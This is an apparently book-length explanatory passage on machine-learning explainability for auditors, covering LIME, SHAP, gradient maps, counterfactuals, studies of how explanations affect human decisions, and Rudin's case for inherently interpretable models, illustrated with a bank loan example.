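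Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original case, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the complicated model's output and g(z) is the simple model's. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Ω is a complexity penalty that limits the explanation to a few inputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

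LIME's explanation depends on how wide a range the copies cover. Suppose the trees give people with one missed payment a repayment probability of 0.8 if they earn less than 150,000 and 0.3 if they earn more, and the bank refuses someone on 160,000. If LIME samples only incomes between 155,000 and 165,000, the fitted line is flat, so income seems not to matter. If it samples 120,000, 140,000, 160,000, 180,000 and 200,000 and weights them equally, the best-fitting line falls by 0.075 for every extra 10,000. Neither line shows the drop at 150,000, which is the reason for the refusal.

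Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear near the case, and suggest telling users how well the simple model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process has several sources of uncertainty. For example, the copies are generated at random, so a second run can give a somewhat different explanation.

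### Shapley values: dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of a method called SHAP. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs of one case one at a time, and records how far each input moves the expected output. Since the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. The credit for input i is

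φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions when crediting a model's inputs for its output. The credits must add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output, and a missing input must get no credit. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, that input's credit must not fall.

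For a linear formula with unrelated inputs, each credit is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 55,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 missed payments, and so scores 0.75. Our declined applicant scored −1.0, so the credits must add up to −1.75. Income gets 0.02 × (50 − 55) = −0.1, the debt ratio gets −0.3 and missed payments get −1.35.

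Earlier, this applicant's income of 50,000 added 1 to the score because it was compared with no income. Compared with the average income, it lowers the score slightly, and both results are correct. If the applicant is instead compared with people who only just qualified, whose average debt ratio was 0.5, debt's contribution changes from −0.3 to +0.3. An auditor can therefore conclude little from an attribution without knowing what the method compared the applicant with.

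Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs form eight sets, but Rotterdam's 315 inputs form more than 10⁹⁴, so software has to sample the sets or use shortcuts designed for particular types of model.

### One model, two sets of Shapley values

The formula also doesn't specify how to fill in the inputs that are still unknown. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show why this matters using a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. Both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the average output is 0.5. For the case (1, 1) the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

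One version of the method draws the unknown input from the whole dataset regardless of the known input, which breaks the correlation, while the other preserves the correlation by drawing only from cases that match the known input.

| What is known | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
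| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation is broken, revealing x1 first adds 0.5 and revealing x2 afterwards adds nothing. Revealing x2 first also adds nothing, because x1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Revealing x1 then adds 0.5. The average over the two orders is 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2.

If the calculation accounts for the correlation, x2 being 1 implies that x1 is 1. Whichever input comes first therefore gets the whole 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so each averages (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

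The version that breaks the correlation measures how the output would change if someone altered one input and left the others alone. The version that respects it measures how much knowing that input helps to predict the output. In the bank's test file from the first section, missed payments and postcode were perfectly correlated, since everyone with missed payments lived in one postcode and nobody else did. The first version would credit the postcode only if the model used it, while the second would give the same credits whether the model penalised missed payments or the postcode.

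Janzing and colleagues think that breaking the correlation is right in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks the correlation. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that preserves the correlation found more of the 40.

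An explanation that respects correlations between inputs can also help with an audit for discrimination. If a model doesn't use a sensitive characteristic but depends on inputs closely related to it, this kind of explanation would give the characteristic some credit.

Both versions have drawbacks, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Breaking the correlation means running the model on unrealistic inputs, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. Respecting the correlation requires another model of how the inputs relate. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the version that respects the correlation but approximated it with the other, as most software does. An auditor who receives "SHAP values" should therefore ask which version was used.

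### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows, for each input, how fast the model's output would change if that input increased slightly. These rates are the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, whereas training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. For a photograph, this gives a number for every pixel, which software can draw as a heat map called a saliency map. Calculating gradients exactly normally requires white-box access.

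A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. In the loan model, the gradient of the repayment probability p with respect to missed payments is −0.9 × p × (1 − p). This is about −0.18 for our declined applicant. For the millionaire with 15 missed payments, it is only about −0.002, even though those missed payments took 13.5 off the score. The millionaire's repayment probability was 99.8%, so close to 1 that small changes hardly affect it.

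Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, addresses this by moving in a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the actual case x and adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

If the baseline is the average applicant, the probability falls from 0.68 to 0.27 for our declined applicant. Missed payments account for 0.32 of the fall, the debt ratio for 0.07 and income for 0.02. If the baseline is zero for every input, a common choice, income contributes +0.23, so the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an input's contribution, as it can with Shapley values.

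### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision. For a refused applicant x, it looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′), subject to the model's score f(x′) ≥ 0.5. Someone has to decide how to measure distance, including how large a difference in income should count as much as one missed payment.

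They also have to rule out impossible changes, because our applicant can't undo two missed payments. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, describes several ways companies do this. Some start with the inputs that have the largest SHAP values and try changes until one works. Another company finds groups of approved applicants who resemble the refused one and looks at where that applicant falls short. Two companies use search algorithms that leave out inputs nobody can change within a year.

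A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be bad advice. For example, an income of 100,000 would get our applicant the loan, but about 78,300 would be enough if the pay rise also lowered the debt ratio. One refusal also has many counterfactuals, so a bank could always mention income and leave out the input that an auditor would find most troubling.

### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

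Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by replacing the learned weights in image-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change too.

Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced maps that barely changed. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values were soon unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of a bird was still visible. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the picture remains visible regardless of what the network computes.

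The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method is reliable, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

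Methods for text can have similar problems. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods in a setting where the model should have learned nothing from particular words or positions. The methods still favoured some words and positions over others. An auditor could easily mistake this bias in the method for a bias in the model.

### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They considered explanations to be in conflict if the methods chose different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

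The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants that has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and worse still on news articles. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when both worked with patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement).

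In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For example, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value describes a comparison with the average. This becomes a problem when a bank's letter or an auditor's report lists the "main reasons" for a decision without explaining what was measured.

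Faithfulness can be measured in several ways, and the measures can disagree about the same explanation. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls when the inputs named in the explanation are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those inputs are kept. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who has five missed payments and debts of twice their income, and either would be enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only the missed payments does well on sufficiency, because they alone lead to a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse without them.

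*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Some measures are also too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that integrated gradients and SHAP are designed to pass one common check, which tests whether the credits given to the input features add up to the change in the output.

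Still, the better methods can identify words that affect a model's answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested attributions for a small language model on 100 cases. On one reasoning task, removing the words that a variant of SHAP ranked highest cut the probability of the model's answer by 0.66 on average. LIME and two versions of SHAP consistently did better than both random choice and deleting one word at a time.

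### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that attribution methods that are complete and linear can be no better than guesswork for certain questions. A method is complete if the credits it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

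Suppose a model uses only income, and a third of applicants earn 20,000, a third 50,000 and a third 80,000. The model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the average is 0.5. For someone on 50,000, completeness requires the credit for income to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Two versions of this model could differ between 45,000 and 55,000, with the probability rising from 0.4 to 0.6 in one and falling from 0.6 to 0.4 in the other. Both give income a credit of zero, so the applicant can't tell from the credit whether a small pay rise would help or hurt.

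The theorem generalises this to any auditor who uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input near one case. The auditor's chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest to judge, plus the chance for the hardest falling model, can't exceed 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to small changes in an input at all.

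The result applies only to models from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as ordinary neural networks are. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, and the auditor must have no other information about the model or its training. The proof concerns the worst case and covers only the version of SHAP that breaks the correlation, although the researchers expect a similar result for the other version.

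A worst-case result may not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, and checked each attribution against the effect of changing the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

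More recent results are similar. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to 116 features inside a language model, then altered those features to measure their effects. The size of the credit a feature received correlated modestly with the size of its effect (0.26 to 0.28), but the sign of the credit didn't reliably predict the direction of the effect.

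Correlated inputs cause a further problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete here means that it orders every pair of inputs. If missed payments and postcode carry the same information, retraining may switch the model from relying on one to relying on the other. A faithful ranking would have to change with the model, so it wouldn't be stable. Refused applicants might then get different reasons after routine retraining, even though the bank's decisions had hardly changed.

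One workaround is to group closely related inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when some inputs are correlated, attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions, but attributions to groups can succeed.

Under the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the methods they studied still recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, and a gradient is still reliable for small enough changes. An auditor can also skip the attribution and query the model. In the example above, two queries, at 45,000 and 55,000, show whether the probability rises or falls. The number of queries needed grows quickly in harder cases. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a response to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

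### How the tools did on credit models

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools on finding the reasons for refusing someone credit, which lenders already have to do. They used American credit records from 2009 to 2017 and models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Five companies' tools and four open-source ones each had to name four reasons for refusing each of 3,000 applicants.

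The researchers checked the reasons in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values for the four inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, these applicants should have been refused too. Second, they improved the four inputs and compared the fall in predicted risk of default with the fall from improving four random inputs or four closely correlated ones.

Four of the tools did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models. All four used SHAP and chose the inputs that raised the predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign, did reasonably well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Ignoring the sign is an odd choice here, because it can put an input that helped the applicant on the list of reasons for refusal. Some tools did no better than random or correlated inputs.

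The good tools also largely agreed with one another. Most of their disagreements disappeared when the researchers combined related inputs, such as 30-day, 60-day and 90-day mortgage arrears, into one category.

However, improving the four named inputs often wasn't enough to reverse a refusal by a complex model, because each of its hundreds of inputs has only a small effect. The companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic route to approval within a year, and again did worse on complex models. Dropping the few inputs that contributed most to racial or other disparities, as companies recommended, didn't significantly improve fairness and made the models less accurate. Methods that searched automatically for fairer models worked much better. A tool can therefore correctly identify inputs related to a problem without showing how to fix it.

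The study was limited because nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers could only compare the tools with one another and with the random and correlated inputs. The models were also simpler to build than those that lenders use. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the work, though some of the results showed weaknesses in the tools.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Bilodeau and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. Blattner and colleagues tested whether the named inputs separate refused applicants from approved ones and whether improving them lowers the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues asked how the output responds to small changes in each input. SHAP compares a case with the average applicant, so it is better suited to questions about what makes someone a worse risk than most. Credit models may also behave more regularly than the worst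 case allows, since a larger debt usually raises the predicted risk.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tables of data, found that no explanation method was the most accurate in all conditions. It recommends showing users how well the chosen method performs.

### What an auditor can still do with an explanation

An explanation can suggest what to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on new posts from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the posts' headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were about atheism. An accuracy figure would not have revealed the program's reliance on such words. An auditor could have checked whether LIME was right by deleting "Posting" from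 some posts and running the program again.

Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check. If the bank tells our applicant that an income of 100,000 would have been enough, the auditor can submit that application and see whether the model approves it. The auditor can also submit it with an income of 99,000, which the model refuses, to confirm that 100,000 is the real threshold. The check takes two queries, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the bank produced the explanation. But it has to use the deployed model, including its cut-off and any other rules.

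Auditors can test attributions in a similar way. Suppose the bank's letter gives missed payments as the main reason for the refusal. That reason passes the test if removing the missed payments gets the loan approved, whereas lowering the debt ratio to the average of 0.3 only raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.33. To judge the bank's letters in general, the auditor could repeat the test for several hundred refused applicants and compare the named inputs with random ones, as Blattner and colleagues did. When two reasons are each enough for a refusal, or when inputs normally move together, the auditor has to change them together.

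*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of test in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of changing the inputs within a stated margin, and if training prepared the model for changes of that kind. The second requirement matters because a model's response to an impossible applicant is poor evidence of how it treats real ones.

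Testing is especially important when the explanation comes from the company under audit, which can supply a misleading one. A bank that reports SHAP values to its validators should therefore let them query the model too. But these tests cover only the cases and changes that someone thinks to try. This is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for making high-stakes decisions with models people can read directly.

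## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. Suppose a loan officer learns that our declined applicant scored 1.75 below the average applicant, and that the two missed payments account for 1.35 of this. The explanation matches the formula exactly. But if the bank wrongly recorded those payments as missed, the officer can't discover the error from the explanation, and having a clear reason for the refusal may make the officer less likely to check.

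The loan officer is a decision-maker who has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to follow a model's advice on one case. An auditor examines many cases to find out whether the model has a fault. Researchers have mostly run experiments on decision-makers, though a few have given participants tasks closer to an auditor's.

### Doctors who receive bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists,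 the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical software to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises a randomised trial of this idea, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of respiratory failure and asked them to judge the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Half then saw a model's ratings alone, and half also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the ratings.

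When the model was reasonably accurate, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. Each clinician was also assigned three cases with a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. On these cases, accuracy fell below the starting level by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the heat maps' effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. The heat maps may therefore have helped somewhat, but probably not enough to offset the biased model's effect on accuracy.

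The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. But a clinician who saw three such cases was unlikely to notice a pattern. An auditor with several hundred heat maps could sort them by age and see the highlighted areas shift from the lungs to the bones in the oldest patients.

### Does it help to see the whole formula?

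*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used the model itself as the explanation, so there was no doubt that the explanation was faithful. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear formula that used either two inputs or eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

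People who saw the two-input formula predicted its outputs best, so they had the first of the three grades of understanding described earlier. But they were no more inclined to follow the model when it was right, and seeing the formula made them worse at correcting one large error. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation between participants, but it appeared again among 750 new participants when the researchers scaled prices down to ordinary American levels.

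The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In another, people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who had seen the formula in the first two experiments.

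The model's advice could also make people's estimates worse. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had the advice were less accurate than people without it.

### Looking for an unknown fault

Auditors often don't know what kind of fault they are looking for. To study this situation, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading cues, such as a text tag or a blurred background (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't deploy it) to 5 (definitely deploy it). They told a randomly chosen group of participants beforehand that the model might rely on a misleading cue.

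| What participants saw | Median rating of the faulty model, no warning | Median rating of the faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient maps | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most influenced the model | 3 | 3 |
| A test of how much the model relied on named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's typical rating only to the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images also gave a sound model a 3, so they had become more cautious but no better at telling the two models apart. The typical participant rejected the faulty model only when given both a warning and the concept test. Someone has to name a concept before the test can check for it, so the test can't show that a model relies on tags unless someone thinks of tags.

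Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer. Gradient maps often highlighted a tag even when the model ignored it, so an auditor who trusted them could report a fault that didn't exist. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed that a model depended on background blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It compares explanations of models that rely on such a cue with explanations of models that don't. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information that could expose the fault. An auditor would still have to notice that information, and usually has no clean version of the model for comparison.

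### Data scientists who trusted their tools

Harmanpreet Kaur led two studies of people whose work is much closer to auditing. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset on incomes, a trained model and a tool for explaining it. Some got SHAP, and others got a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so it can be read directly. The researchers tested whether the data scientists would uncover six common problems, and gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The data scientists found 2.5 of the six on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

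For one planted problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One of the others remarked that 38 had the highest positive influence on income, didn't know why, and decided that it made sense.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts altered to show the least important inputs as the most important and vice versa. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating for deployment.

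Neither study had a comparison group without tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar dataset and model. The group without a ready-made explanation tool had to find or write code for most of the charts they wanted, and got 59% of the answers right, or about three questions. The four groups with tools got between 41% and 44% right, or about two questions.

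The group without tools also spent almost 20 minutes on the questions, while those with tools spent three to five. Kaur and colleagues attribute the difference to satisficing, or stopping at the first answer that seems good enough. Many participants with tools chose whatever stood out most on a chart, even when it was wrong. The study can't separate the harm done by the charts from the benefit of spending longer with the data, but either way the tools led people to stop too early.

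### Where explanations have helped

Recent medical studies have more encouraging results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with AI advice alone and 82.7% accurate when it came with explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding gradient maps as explanations brought it to 88.5%, but this further increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

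Reviews find similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. A wider meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that adding explanations to AI advice improves performance only slightly on average. It also found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the small average gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

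Explanations seem to help more when they give readers information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments in which people judged text with help from AI. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive writing, but explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could already see. Similarly, a loan officer with the applicant's file open learns little from an explanation that cites "two missed payments". But if the explanation revealed that the model had counted a blank credit history as a perfect one, the officer might well change the decision.

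People also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. With explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern.

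### What carries over to auditors

The discouraging experiments can be criticised for giving untrained people short tasks and early tools. The criticism about training is the weakest, because Jabbour's participants were clinicians and those in *Interpretability Gone Bad* had practised machine learning for more than three years on average. In that experiment, people with more experience of machine learning or explanation tools were no less prone to satisficing, although the more experienced data scientists in the 2020 survey were less easily misled by scrambled charts.

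Newer tools haven't solved the problem either. The 2024 experiment included two interactive dashboards, which did no better than static charts and took more effort to use. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), some of the explanations came from a language model. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they read an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 30% of people who saw only the AI's predictions did better than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations designed to persuade. An auditor should therefore be wary of fluent explanations from a company that wants the model to pass.

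The objection about short tasks is stronger. The typical study in Berger's re-analysis had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. An auditor may have weeks and can choose which cases to examine. Suppose a hospital's model relies on a tag that appears in 1% of X-rays. A random sample of 20 X-rays has an 82% chance of containing no tag, and then no heat map could highlight one. With 300 X-rays, that chance falls to about 5%.

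An auditor can also run experiments, which matters even more because heat maps give false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed which of their models were faulty by adding the cue to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the answer associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a tag can run the same test with black-box access. The test gives immediate feedback on whether the suspicion is correct, but not on whether the patient had pneumonia.

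More time won't help auditors who accept the first plausible story, as Kaur's data scientists did with the 38-year-olds. Auditors could borrow a precaution from the apartment experiments and write down what they expect the model to do, and which inputs should matter, before they open the explanation. They could also use software to flag unusual cases that they might otherwise miss among the charts.

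An audit team can also measure how often it misses faults. A colleague plants several faults in a copy of the model or its data, and the team looks for them without knowing what they are. If the team finds only three of six, its failure to find faults in the real model is weak evidence that there are none. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, because a team that is good at finding text tags may still miss a blurred background.

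## Should high-stakes decisions use only models that can be read directly?

Auditors wouldn't need to test explanations if they could read the model itself, as they can with the loan formula. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should normally use such inherently interpretable models, whose own workings serve as the explanation.

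### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched everything a complex model computes, it would be a simpler form of the same model, and the company could use it instead. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation and have no way of knowing it.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped explain them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those two inputs, in a way a linear model can't capture.

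Rudin next argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data form a table of meaningful inputs, such as age and income. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models' results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

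Rudin concludes that regulators could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model is equally accurate. A weaker policy would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. Rudin sees no solution without such policies, because companies profit from keeping their models secret and nobody has a business plan for selling a model as simple as a three-line rule.

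The argument that a perfect explanation would have to be a copy of the model is convincing for a whole model but not for a single decision. "We would have approved you with an income of 100,000" is exactly true of the loan model but describes only a small part of it. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals because an applicant may have several routes to approval, and the company can't tell which would be easiest. That makes the statement less useful to the applicant, but it is still true.

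### Three kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user checks in order. This one predicts whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, predict no.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but software called CORELS learned it from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, describe how. CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

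share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

CORELS learned its rules from data on 6,217 people, with a penalty (λ) of 0.005 per rule, so each extra rule had to correct at least 31 mistakes. A version that also considered sex had about 122 conditions to choose from, which gives about 25 billion ordered choices of five. CORELS avoids checking them all. If the error and penalty from a list's first few rules already add up to more than the total for the best complete list found so far, it drops every list that begins with those rules. When it finishes, it has proved that no better list of this kind exists for the training data.

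A point score is a linear formula with whole-number weights, and doctors use hundreds of them. Suppose the bank converts its loan formula into points worth 0.3 each. An applicant starts with 3 points, gains one for every full 15,000 of income, and loses one for every 0.1 of debt ratio and three for every missed payment. The bank approves anyone with a total of zero or more. Our declined applicant scores 3 + 3 − 4 − 6 = −4, which a loan officer can work out without a calculator.

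But rounding changes some decisions. Someone with an income of 55,000, a debt ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment scores exactly zero under the formula and gets the loan, but scores −1 under the point system and is refused. Rudin says that rounding a logistic regression tends to make it less accurate. The RiskSLIM algorithm therefore searches directly for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that best fit the data, with a penalty for each input it uses.

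An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Logistic regression is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. In the validation example, 900 in 1,000 borrowers repaid with no missed payments, 650 with one and 600 with two. Those rates convert to scores of 2.20, 0.62 and 0.41. A more flexible additive model could subtract 1.58 for the first missed payment and only 0.21 for the second, whereas the logistic regression formula subtracts 0.9 each time. An auditor can see the difference at once on a graph.

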